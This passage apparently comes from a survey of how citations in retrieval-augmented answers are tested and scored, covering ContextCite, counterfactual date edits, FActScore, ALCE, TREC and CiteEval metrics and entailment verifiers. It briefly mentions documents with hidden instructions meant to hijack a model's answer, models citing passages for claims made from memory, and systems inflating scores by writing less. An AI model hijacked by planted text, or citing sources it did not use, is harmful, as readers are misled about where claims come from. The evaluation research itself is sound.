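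Khan and Bhuyan also dropped the restriction to recurring fragments. Even with nothing planted, the chosen four words recurred in 60 to 74% of answers because the model tends to repeat itself. Recurrence therefore doesn't show that the planted text had any effect.

Planting the words in a retrieved but uncited passage moved the citation in 14.0% of sentences on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a dataset of web pages. Without the planted words, the rate is zero by design, because the test uses only passages that the model had not cited for that sentence. For passages from unrelated questions, the rate without planted words had to come from a separate run, in which the model and its variants cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

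The 57% and 14% figures come from different models on the same dataset, and Command R+ could add a citation without penalty, so the drop doesn't show that models have improved.

Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents from 2025 that other researchers had trained from this model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. The only clear difference in 12 comparisons was that one agent did three percentage points worse on the web pages. The test could have missed changes smaller than about seven points, and the agents had to work from five fixed passages although they had been trained to search for themselves. Still, the result makes sense because the reward ignored citations.

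Khan and Bhuyan point out that even this version allows another interpretation. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the answer. Citing it could be a clumsy way of following instructions.

### Removing a source and watching the probability

Another way to test for causal use is to remove the source. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can delete a document from the prompt and calculate how probable the model's original answer would have been without it. If the probability falls sharply, the document influenced the answer.

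The three examples below show how this works, each with two documents and invented probabilities. In the first, a newspaper article gives the year of Lindmere's ban and a bus timetable does not. In the second, the newspaper article and the council's minutes both give the year. In the third, two encyclopedia pages give the capital of Germany, which the model also knows from its training.

| Documents in the prompt | Article and timetable | Article and minutes | Two pages on Berlin |
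|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Only the first | 90% | 88% | 88% |
| Only the second | 10% | 88% | 88% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 85% |

Removing one document at a time works well in the first example. Without the article, the probability falls from 90% to 10%, and without the timetable it doesn't change. In the second example, the same procedure makes both documents look useless, since each can replace the other. The result is exactly the same in the third example, where the model hardly needs the documents. Only removing both documents at once distinguishes the second example from the third.

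ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced, therefore removes random combinations of sources. Let *v* be a list with a 1 for each source that stays and a 0 for each that goes, and let *f(v)* be the probability of the original answer given the sources that stay. The method converts each probability into log-odds, *g(v)* = ln[*f(v)* / (1 − *f(v)*)], because log-odds have no upper or lower limit and suit a linear model better. It then fits

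*g(v)* ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

and uses each weight *w* as the score of one source.

For the article and the minutes, the log-odds are 2.20 with both documents, 1.99 with either one and −2.20 with neither. The best-fitting weights are about 2.2 for each document, so both get credit. For the two pages on Berlin, the weights are only about 0.23. These figures leave out a penalty that ContextCite adds to push small weights to zero. Because the fitted model adds separate effects, it can't represent the fact that one document is enough. It predicts a probability of 73% with only the article or only the minutes, but the true figure is 88%.

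In practice the sources are usually sentences. One context in the paper has 98 of them, which allows 2⁹⁸ combinations, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues got a good fit from 32 random combinations because only a few sentences mattered. On three datasets, removing the sentences with the highest ContextCite scores consistently lowered the probability of the answer at least as much as removing the sentences other methods picked.

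Later methods mostly try to reduce computation or use more of the model's output. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing each source in turn, with less computation. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also removes one sentence at a time, but compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, not just the tokens it wrote. Any method that removes sources one at a time can still overlook redundant ones.

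The Berlin example has a deeper problem that no choice of combinations solves. The probability of 85% without any documents shows that the model could have answered from memory, but not that it did so when the documents were there.

### Changing a fact in the source

Abbas and colleagues avoid this problem by making the documents contradict the model's memory. They take an answer containing a number, usually a date, that also appears in the retrieved passages. They replace that number with a false one throughout the passages and ask the question again. If the model gives the false number, it relied on the passages, and if it repeats the original, it relied on memory. They discard answers that contain neither.

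After one such change, a model wrote that the first iPhone came out on 29 June 1967, which was absurd but faithful to the passages. When asked about the Seljuk Empire, the same model correctly wrote that the empire began in 1037, but cited two passages that now gave the year as 1866.

The test covered six small open models from 2024, with 800 questions each. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of claims from memory rose with model size from 1.2% to 13.3%, perhaps because larger models remember more. It was highest in Llama-3.1-8B, at 15.7%. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. The largest model tested has under 15 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the trend continues in the much larger models that most people use. Someone who controls the retrieved passages could run the test on a closed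 model, because it needs only the model's answers.

These rates depend heavily on the false date. The 7B version of Qwen2.5 answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an impossible date is reasonable, so the smaller changes probably give a better estimate of how often the model answers from memory instead of its sources. It is better still to report the false date and add that the passages seem to be wrong, as the largest Qwen model did in about a quarter of all its cases. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as relying on the passages, and without them the model's rate would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%.

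An early version of the test produced rates about twice as high because it left the passage titles unchanged. A model could take the right year from the title "2016 Summer Olympics" while the text below it gave the year as 2029, and the test would count the answer as coming from memory.

Abbas and colleagues also checked whether an entailment verifier could pick out the claims a model had made from memory. The verifier's average AUROC was 0.51, where AUROC is the chance that it rates a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, and 0.5 is guessing. They argue that this failure is structural, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a sound argument about ordinary post-rationalisation, but it doesn't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the true date from every passage. The cited passages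 therefore contradicted the claims from memory, and a competent verifier should have noticed. The result is better evidence of the weakness of these verifiers, which were small models, than of the limits of checking support.

Removing context did little better. On the 7B model, ContextCite scored 0.51 and removing one passage at a time scored 0.54. Abbas and colleagues suggest that deleting a passage only withdraws support for an answer, whereas a false date forces the model to choose. The best methods, which compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, averaged 0.79 over the six models. Even then, more than half of the claims the detector flagged were false alarms.

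The main reason is that these methods detect what a model can answer without its sources. The 7B model could produce the right number without any passages for 220 claims, but it still followed the altered passages for 191 of them. Models were more likely to depart from their sources when they could answer without them, but they still usually followed them.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, tested which parts of Llama-3.1-8B's internal state make it start a citation. They gave the model each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of its internal state from one run into the other. Citation depended heavily on whether the name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that citing can run in parallel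 to answering and relies on shallow matching, which would help explain why a few planted words can attract a citation. But they studied one model with one document at a time and did not trace how the model produces its answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate.

### Who needs to know what the model used

Support may be enough for someone checking a claim. If the council's minutes record the ban on leaf blowers, they are good evidence for it whether the chatbot used them to write its answer or found them afterwards. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, define context attribution as finding the sentences that fully support an answer. In their user study, people who saw such sentences checked answers faster and more accurately.

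Abbas and colleagues object that a passage that agrees with a claim does not confirm it unless the passage led the model to make the claim. This seems too strong. The value of the minutes as evidence depends on how the council keeps them, not on how the chatbot found them. The real danger is that a model searching for support for an answer it has already generated may cite the one page that agrees and omit three that don't. The reader then sees a supported claim and has no reason to look for the other pages.

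Wallat and colleagues are more concerned with readers who can't check an answer against its source. Legal and medical documents are often too hard for the people who ask about them, and such readers may judge an answer by the reputation of its source. If an answer cites a medical journal, they may assume it reflects what the journal published. That assumption has no basis when the model answered from memory, even if the article happens to agree with the answer.

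An auditor, or a company that runs such a system, has a more direct interest in causal use. Suppose a hospital's assistant gives the right dose of a drug and cites the hospital's guideline, but answers from memory. Every citation is supported until the hospital changes the guideline, after which the assistant may keep recommending the old dose. An auditor could not detect this problem beforehand from a support score, but could do so by putting a false dose into a test copy of the guideline and checking whether the assistant repeats it.

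Causal methods can also find a source that misled the model. If the model misreads a report, a search for supporting text may find nothing, while ContextCite should point to the sentence the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on documents with hidden instructions meant to hijack the answer. It ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

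Giving readers a source that supports a claim can conflict with citing only the sources the model used. Wallat and colleagues argue that a claim from memory should carry no citation, or should name the model's memory as its source. A system that followed this advice would have lower citation recall, and its readers would have no page to check for those claims. On this view, methods that cite after writing are unfaithful by design, but Saxena and colleagues found that they can recover more of the right citations. Such a system could label its citations as evidence found afterwards, which would be honest and still let readers check the claims. A system that cites while writing can't do this reliably, because no current detector can identify which claims came from memory.

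## From judged claims to an attribution score

Two evaluators who agree on the contents of every source can still report different scores for the same answer. They may divide the answer into different claims, expect citations for different sentences, or treat partial support differently. One may also read a sentence's sources together while the other reads them one at a time.

### Whole answers, sentences and atomic facts

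Rashkin and colleagues had annotators rate whole outputs, but left the choice of what unit to rate to whoever uses the scores. Rating the whole output avoids splitting it, but a failing grade doesn't show which sentence caused it. Later citation measures mostly rate sentences.

Even a sentence can be too large a unit to judge as a whole. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) checked short biographies written by three systems against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

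Min and colleagues therefore score atomic facts, which are short sentences with one piece of information each. An older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, proposed a split of each biography, one group of annotators corrected it, and another group checked each fact. If *A* is the list of atomic facts in a response and *C* is the source of knowledge, the score of the response is

*f* = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of facts in *A*)

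A system's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues illustrate the method with two biographies that score 66.7% and 10%. An all-or-nothing rating would give both 0, although the first is far more accurate.

FActScore checks each fact in an answer against a source the evaluator chooses, rather than the sources the answer cites. To get an attribution score from it, an evaluator has to check each fact against the cited sources instead.

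The score also depends on how finely someone splits the text. For example, the leaf-blower sentence can score anywhere from 0 to 75% if its only source is the newspaper article, which has no figures for complaints.

| Facts | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| The council banned petrol leaf blowers in 2021; complaints fell by a third | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| The council banned petrol leaf blowers in 2021; complaints fell; the fall was a third | 1 of 3 | 33% |
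| The council banned leaf blowers; the ban covers petrol models; it dates from 2021; complaints fell by a third | 3 of 4 | 75% |

All four are reasonable ways to read the sentence. Because every fact has the same weight, the half that is split into more facts counts for more.

Min and colleagues explicitly assume that all facts have equal weight, that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these fit the assumptions reasonably well. An answer about a political dispute that cites six websites would fit them much worse.

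When compound claims were left whole, the automatic verifier tended to accept them on evidence for only part of each claim, according to an error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). But splitting a claim too finely may leave fragments that don't make sense alone. A rater can't judge "The fall was a third" without knowing what fell, so someone has to rewrite it as "Noise complaints in Lindmere fell by a third", much as AIS replaces a sentence with its explicature. The rewritten fact is no longer minimal, since it also contains the claim that complaints fell.

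*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between minimal facts and facts that stand alone, in which neither extreme is ideal. Its prompt for splitting a claim into facts requires every name, number, date and qualifier in the claim to appear in at least one fact, with nothing added. One version of the method then checks each fact again with the full claim as context.

Outright mistakes in splitting seem to do less damage. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 automatic splits that found problems in 11. Five slightly changed the meaning and two left a pronoun or similar reference unexplained. Correcting the faulty splits changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120. This check covered errors under only one splitting policy, but *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal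 Claim Verification* (2025) cites several earlier findings that the choice of policy affects verification results without consistently improving them.

Checking facts separately can miss whether they concern the same person, as well as the order of events. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph about Dick Hanley that combines the lives of two men, a swimmer and a man from American football. Wikipedia supports each fact for one of the two men, so the paragraph has a FActScore of 100% even though it describes a person who never existed.

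### Which sentences need a citation

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) expect a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempt only sentences such as questions to the user and a system's remarks about itself. In ALCE, the citation benchmark by Gao and colleagues, every sentence counts toward the score, so one like "I'm happy to help" would lower it, but they found that such sentences were rare.

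An evaluator can exclude a sentence that needs no citation, count it as a failure or count it as a success. Suppose six of an answer's ten sentences have full support, two lack it and two need no citation. The score is 75% if the evaluator excludes the last two, 60% if they count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

FActScore has a similar problem because it counts irrelevant facts against a system. In the biographies by Perplexity, a system with web search, annotators marked about 16% of the facts as irrelevant, often because Perplexity had copied search results that had little to do with the person. These facts lowered its score from about 85% to 71.5%. FActScore also leaves out prompts that a system declines to answer, so a cautious system can raise its score by writing less.

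### Partial support and joint support

AIS and ALCE have only two grades, fully supported and not fully supported. Adding a third grade for partial support preserves more information, but Min and colleagues object that its definition can be subjective and lead to low agreement. They use atomic facts partly to avoid this grade. Gao and colleagues left it out because no existing model could detect partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it.

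The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses three grades: full support earns 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation required systems to cite passages for each sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how human assessors graded the results and compares their grades with a language model's.

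Partial support was common enough for its weight to matter. Of 6,742 grades that people assigned without seeing the model's grade, 41% were full support, 25% partial and 35% none. The average grade is 0.53 under TREC's weights, but it would be 0.41 if partial support counted as 0 and 0.65 if it counted as 1.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to combine sources, as in the example of the coup in Kinshasa. Liu and colleagues have annotators grade each citation and then judge whether all the cited pages together fully support the sentence. They ignore where in the sentence each citation appears, because it is often unclear which words a citation is meant to cover.

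TREC's assessors look only at the first citation in each sentence, because systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence and checking them all would have used up the budget on a few questions. The organisers kept the grades, the weights and the first-citation rule for a second year, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026).

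### The formulas for recall and precision

A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high citation recall, since the supporting page would be among those cited, but very low citation precision. Most evaluations therefore report both.

In ALCE, an answer consists of statements *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and *C*ᵢ is the set of passages that statement *s*ᵢ cites. An entailment model supplies the judgements: φ(*p*, *s*) is 1 if the text *p*, which can be several passages joined together, entails statement *s*, and 0 otherwise. The recall of a statement is

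*r*ᵢ = 1 if *C*ᵢ is not empty and φ(*C*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) = 1; otherwise *r*ᵢ = 0

and the citation recall of the answer is the average over its statements:

citation recall = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

Citation precision depends on a rule for irrelevant citations. A citation *c* in *C*ᵢ is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- φ(*c*, *s*ᵢ) = 0, so the passage does not support the statement alone.
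- φ(*C*ᵢ without *c*, *s*ᵢ) = 1, so the other passages support the statement without it.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Citation precision is the average of these scores over all citations in the answer. The rule allows two citations that each support the whole statement, because people often cite extra sources for important claims, such as medical advice.

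Liu and colleagues calculate recall in the same way, except that people make the judgements and only statements about the outside world count. Their precision is

citation precision = (*T*fs + *T*ps) / *N*

where *N* is the number of citations and *T*fs is the number that fully support their statements. *T*ps is the number of partially supporting citations that meet two further conditions: the statement's citations together give full support, and none of them does so alone. Two pages that each support a different half of a sentence both count under this rule. Liu and colleagues also combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, citation F1:

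F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At TREC, *w* is the grade of a sentence's first citation, and a sentence with no citation gets 0:

weighted precision = (sum of *w*) / (number of sentences with a citation)

weighted recall = (sum of *w*) / (number of sentences)

### One answer under each set of rules

Suppose a chatbot writes these four sentences about Lindmere.

| Sentence | Cited sources | Support |
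|---|---|---|
| A. Lindmere council banned petrol leaf blowers in 2021 and set the fine at £200. | A newspaper article on the 2021 ban, then a council page that lists the fine | Full, but only from both together |
| B. Most residents approve of the ban. | A survey with that result | Full |
| C. Noise complaints fell by a third the next year. | A report that complaints fell that year, with no figure | Partial |
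| D. Two neighbouring towns have since passed similar bans. | None | None |

The whole answer fails a strict AIS rating because C and D contain unsupported details. A has three facts (the ban, its year and the fine), B has one, C has two and D has one. The cited sources support five of these seven facts, so the atomic score is higher, at 71%.

| | ALCE, each sentence | ALCE, each citation | TREC, first citation |
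|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | no citation | 0 |
| Recall | 2/4 = 0.50 | | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Precision | | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

In ALCE, neither of A's citations is irrelevant, because removing either one leaves the sentence without full support. C's citation gets no credit because the sentence is not fully supported. Liu and colleagues' rules also give a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.75, for an F1 of 0.60. If D were a question to the user, these rules would exclude it and recall would rise to 0.67, but ALCE would still count it.

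ALCE and TREC give the same recall here by coincidence. ALCE gives full credit to A and none to C, while TREC gives each of them half. If the bus timetable replaces C's source, TREC's recall falls to 0.38 but ALCE's doesn't change. If the timetable replaces the council page in A instead, ALCE's recall and precision both fall to 0.25, because the fine no longer has a supporting source. TREC's scores stay the same, since nobody reads the second citation.

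Precision can't penalise citing too much when only the first citation is reviewed, although Thakur and colleagues write that it does. A system could add 19 useless citations after a good one without lowering its precision. They acknowledge that weighted precision and recall are identical whenever every sentence has a citation, and they leave the treatment of multiple citations to future work.

ALCE's rule has the opposite fault: it can lower the score when a useful citation is added. Suppose the chatbot also cites a radio report for sentence A, and the report gives the ban and the year but not the fine. Under ALCE's rule, the newspaper article is now irrelevant because the radio report and the council page support the sentence without it. The radio report is irrelevant for the same reason. ALCE's precision for the answer drops from 0.75 to 0.40, while Liu and colleagues' rises to 0.80. Removing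 one document at a time causes the same problem in tests of what a model used.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which seems to have had little effect in their own data. When people judged ChatGPT's citations on the ambiguous factual questions and gave credit for partial support within a fully supported statement, precision was 76.6, compared with 74.4 under the automatic rule. But *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) compares ALCE's scores with those from a revised set of citation metrics, and there the gap was larger. Precision was 9 to 33 points higher under the revised metrics, while recall was only 1 to 5 points higher. The revision also changed the order of seven models that had worked from examples and then refined their citations. Llama-2-7B fell from first to sixth in precision, and Llama-3-8B rose from sixth to first.

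A system can also score well on both recall and precision without writing a good answer. Gao and colleagues tried using the top search result as the answer, with a citation to itself. This scored 99.4 on both measures but only 20.8 for fluency, compared with 66.6 for ChatGPT's answers. Using just the first two sentences of the passage fixed the fluency problem and still scored 98.7 for citations. However, the share of expected short answers it contained fell to 18.9%, less than half of ChatGPT's share. ALCE therefore reports fluency and correctness along with the citation scores.

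### Looking beyond the cited passage

All these measures compare a statement only with the passages it cites. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that this is too little information to judge a citation. In their example, a chatbot explains inertia and cites the script of a science-fiction film. The script may well entail the sentence, in which case the citation gets full marks even if the search also returned a physics book. Conversely, a source that supports only half a sentence scores zero under ALCE, even when it is the best one the search found and would help a reader.

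They also object to expecting citations for sentences that don't come from any document. A chatbot may repeat the user's question or draw a conclusion from its own earlier sentences, as in "Therefore, an Oreo without the filling has 21.6 calories". Judging such a sentence properly requires the question and the rest of the answer.

In CiteEval, annotators see the question, the full answer and every passage the search returned, and assess each sentence in three steps.

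1. They decide whether the sentence comes from the retrieved passages, the question, earlier sentences in the answer or the model's own knowledge. Only sentences from the retrieved passages go on to the next steps.
2. They edit the citations, giving a reason for each change. They can delete a citation that is misleading, redundant or worse than another source, and add one to supply missing evidence, replace a weaker source or increase credibility.
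3. They rate the original citations from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (excellent), and the average over the rated sentences is the score of the answer.

Three annotators assessed each of 1,200 answers from four models. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.98 on where the sentences came from and 0.77 on the ratings, which is good for a five-point scale. They traced 87% of the sentences to the retrieved passages, so by this standard a rule that requires a citation for every sentence would be wrong for about 13% of them.

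The annotations give less support to the complaint about better sources. Annotators deleted a citation because another source was better in only 1.3% of edits, and added the better source in 1.4%. They added missing evidence much more often, in 11.3% of edits, and ordinary citation recall already detects most of those cases. The result might differ on the open web, where sources vary more in quality than the ten passages annotators saw for each question.

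The exemption for the model's own knowledge is a more serious problem. The instructions place unsupported facts in this category, and annotators don't rate the citations of any sentence in it. Suppose A and B each get a 5, C gets a 3, and one of the retrieved passages reports the neighbouring towns' bans. D should then have cited that passage, so it gets a 1, and the average is 3.5. If no passage mentions the neighbouring towns, D isn't rated and the average rises to 4.3, so the answer scores higher when there is no evidence for one of its claims. CiteEval measures how well a system cites the documents it has, so claims those documents don't support need a separate score.

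Xu and colleagues also built an automatic version, CiteEval-Auto, in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, carries out the same steps. It combines a rating that GPT-4o gives after listing its edits with a rating from a linear formula that assigns a penalty to each type of edit. The researchers fitted the penalties to human ratings of 200 answers and tested the result on the other 1,000.

The table shows the correlation with human ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relation. AutoAIS automatically approximates human AIS ratings, here using ALCE's entailment model. LQAC is a newer measure that uses GPT-4o and allows for partial support. The last two columns include only sentences with citations, since users of many search tools can't see what else the system retrieved.

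| Measure | All citable sentences: per sentence | All citable sentences: per answer | Cited sentences only: per sentence | Cited sentences only: per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteEval-Auto | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| LQAC recall | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| AutoAIS recall | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

CiteEval-Auto clearly predicts these ratings best, but the human raters followed the same guidelines it does, while the other measures were designed to predict something else. Part of its lead over AutoAIS probably comes from using a stronger model, since LQAC recall also does much better than AutoAIS. The lower figures for cited sentences suggest that much of CiteEval-Auto's success comes from detecting missing citations, which is easier than judging the ones that are there. Xu and colleagues say that user studies are still needed to show whether higher ratings lead to better-informed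 readers.

Including uncited sentences can change which system ranks highest. CiteEval-Auto ranks Llama-3-70B above GPT-4o when it counts all citable sentences (0.909 against 0.898), but below GPT-4o when it counts only cited sentences (0.926 against 0.949). LongCite-9B, a model trained to cite in long answers, scores 0.843 on its cited sentences but only 0.564 overall, because it left 44% of its sentences without a citation. The LongCite models scored higher than commercial models when LongCite's developers evaluated them with LQAC. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because LQAC gives the highest score to every sentence that needs no citation, which favours long answers with many such sentences.

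### How little is standardised

In their survey, Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 different metrics in 134 papers, including metrics for fluency, relevance and search quality as well as attribution. Of 19 evaluation frameworks, only ALCE and G-Eval appeared in more than one paper. G-Eval uses a language model to grade qualities such as fluency and coherence. The human evaluations varied so much that few of their metrics appeared in a second paper. The survey's literature search ended in February 2025, too early to include CiteEval.

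ALCE's citation recall and precision come closest to a standard, with 33 papers using them, compared with seven for FActScore. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts their tests of joint support and removal to multimodal documents.

Even "citation precision" has two meanings in these papers. Thirty-three test whether a cited passage supports the statement, while six others compare the citations with a list of correct sources prepared in advance. If the list for sentence B contains only the survey, a citation of a newspaper article that reports the survey's result passes the first test but fails the second.

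## How automatic verifiers decide whether a source supports a claim

ALCE's formulas for recall and precision need φ, a yes-or-no judgement of whether a text supports a statement. Counting shared words can't provide this judgement, because a source that contradicts a claim shares about as many words with it as a source that supports it. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, using SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims with human judgements. On a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical vocabulary), the overlap between claim and evidence averaged 0.064 for supported claims and 0.055 for refuted ones.

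Verifiers use language models and differ mainly in how those models were trained. Some models learned to recognise entailment in general, and some learned to check claims against sources. Others have no special training and follow written instructions.

### Entailment models and AutoAIS

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Researchers use it as a verifier by entering the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

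In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) compared 12 automatic methods of checking a text against its source. They built their own entailment model by fine-tuning T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, on the Adversarial NLI dataset. People wrote the hypotheses in that dataset to fool earlier entailment models.

This was among the three best methods. In another of the three, one model writes questions about the generated text, a second answers them from the source, and a third compares those answers with the ones in the generated text. For "noise complaints fell by a third", a question might be "By how much did noise complaints fall?" This can pinpoint an error, but averaging the results across questions can hide one. A summary of an article about the French politician François Fillon stated that police had questioned him over claims that his wife "worked illegally",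 when the claims were that she had been paid for fake work. Most of the questions had the same answer in both texts, so the summary scored well.

Later papers use the name TRUE for a version of the model that Google released with different training data from the original paper's. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes that data as six datasets related to entailment. Two of them are especially useful for catching small errors. VitaminC contains claims that people wrote from Wikipedia edits, so that the old sentence supports the claim and the new one refutes it, or the reverse. PAWS contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words but often different meanings. In one pair, the first sentence has Tommy Lee producing the tracks and Michael Beinhorn playing the drums, and the second swaps their roles. The released model outputs "1" for entailment and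 "0" for anything else, according to its description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

AutoAIS applies such a model to a whole text. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) defined it in *RARR*, which presents a system for finding evidence for a text and correcting the text to match. Software first rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense alone. For a text *y* with a set *A* of evidence snippets, the score is then

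AutoAIS(*y*, *A*) = average over sentences *s* in *y* of [ highest NLI(*e*, *s*) over snippets *e* in *A* ]

where NLI(*e*, *s*) is the probability that snippet *e* entails sentence *s*. Suppose a text has two sentences and two snippets. The snippets give the first sentence 0.9 and 0.2, and the second 0.4 and 0.6. The highest values are 0.9 and 0.6, so the text scores 0.75.

Bohnet and colleagues instead count any probability of at least 0.5 as a yes, and Slobodkin and colleagues report the share of sentences that the model classifies as supported. The same text scores 100% by that calculation. Two papers can therefore report different quantities under the name "AutoAIS", even when they use the same model.

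### Verifiers trained to check claims

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, introduced AttrScore, which takes a question, an answer and a source and returns one of three labels. "Attributable" means the source fully supports the answer, "contradictory" means the two conflict, and "extrapolatory" means the source has too little information to show either. The last label covers both sources about something else and sources that support only part of the answer.

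Labeled examples of real citation errors were scarce, so Yue and colleagues made their own from a question-answering dataset. In one example, the question is which apostle had a thorn in his side, and the answer in the Wikipedia passage is Paul. The original question, answer and passage make an attributable example. Changing the answer to Phillip makes it contradictory, as does keeping the answer but changing Paul to John in the passage. To make an extrapolatory example, they replaced the passage with one about the letter thorn in Old English. They added existing datasets for fact-checking, entailment and errors in summaries, then trained models of various sizes on the mixture. They acknowledge that their artificial errors may be simpler and less varied than real ones.

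*MiniCheck* (2024) aims for harder examples. It describes a summary of an interview which states that some airlines consider both weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert agrees about weather and disputes only the claim about labour. To catch the error, a verifier has to combine remarks from different parts of the interview and check all four facts in the sentence, because only one is wrong.

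They built one half of their synthetic data by starting from a claim. Applied to "Lindmere council banned petrol leaf blowers in 2021 and set the fine at £200", the method works like this:

1. A language model splits the claim into facts, here the ban and the fine.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For the ban, these could be "The council passed Motion 14 in 2021" and "Motion 14 bans petrol leaf blowers".
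3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences, such as the one explaining Motion 14. This document no longer supports the claim, and GPT-4 checks that the remaining information doesn't fill the gap.
5. Software pairs the documents with smaller claims made from some of the facts. The document without the explanation still supports a claim about the fine alone.

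The same claim appears with a document that supports it and with a nearly identical one that doesn't, so a model can't learn to judge support by whether the topics match.

For the other half, the developers started from real documents. They divided each one into three parts and had GPT-4 summarise each part in a sentence. They then removed sentences from a part one at a time and used GPT-4 to check which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. They also compared each summary with the other two parts of its document.

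The two methods produced 14,000 synthetic examples, to which the developers added 21,000 from Adversarial NLI. The resulting verifier has 770 million parameters and returns a score between 0 and 1. When it was trained without the synthetic examples, its average of sensitivity and specificity fell from 74.7% to 59.9%. When the developers instead simply asked GPT-4 for supporting and unsupporting documents, or had it insert errors into summaries, models trained on the results didn't learn to combine sentences or check every fact. In a small human check, about a fifth of the synthetic examples' labels were wrong.

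In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found that a later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters still has trouble with claims that take several steps of reasoning. They also found that additional synthetic examples with several steps helped with such claims without reducing performance on others.

### Language models that follow instructions

A general language model can act as a verifier if the prompt contains the source, the claim and an explanation of what counts as support. Its output is ordinary text, so software has to extract the verdict. The model's accuracy depends on how the prompt is worded. When Yue and colleagues tried four prompts with ChatGPT, its accuracy on citations from a search engine ranged from 45% to 62%.

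Worked examples can clarify what the instructions leave vague. Seo and colleagues tested 12 general models with instructions alone and again with nine examples, and the examples helped all but one. They suspect that no short instruction can cover all the borderline cases, such as whether a source that gives only a surname supports a claim with the full name.

The prompt can also request an explanation before the verdict. *RARR* uses this method to decide whether to correct a text. One example in its prompt has the claim that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes. The model receives this claim, the question "How often do your nostrils switch?" and an article that gives an average of two hours. It writes that the article implies two hours and the claim implies 45 minutes, and only then concludes that they disagree. Putting the two figures side by side makes the conflict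 hard to overlook. However, this prompt tests only for disagreement, so the claim could pass even if the article didn't mention timing.

Writing an explanation may make a verifier more accurate, as well as helping the reader. In Seo and colleagues' tests, versions of Llama and Qwen trained to reason step by step scored two to four points higher than the ordinary versions. Their training also differed in other ways, so the explanations may not account for the whole gain. MiniCheck gives only a score, so finding which part of a claim is unsupported requires splitting the claim and checking each part separately.

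### From a web page to a verdict

After downloading a source and extracting its text, software usually has to cut the text into pieces, called windows, because many verifiers can't process long documents or are less accurate on them. Yue and colleagues trained AttrScore on inputs of at most 512 tokens, and the three best methods in *TRUE* were all less accurate on sources longer than 200 tokens.

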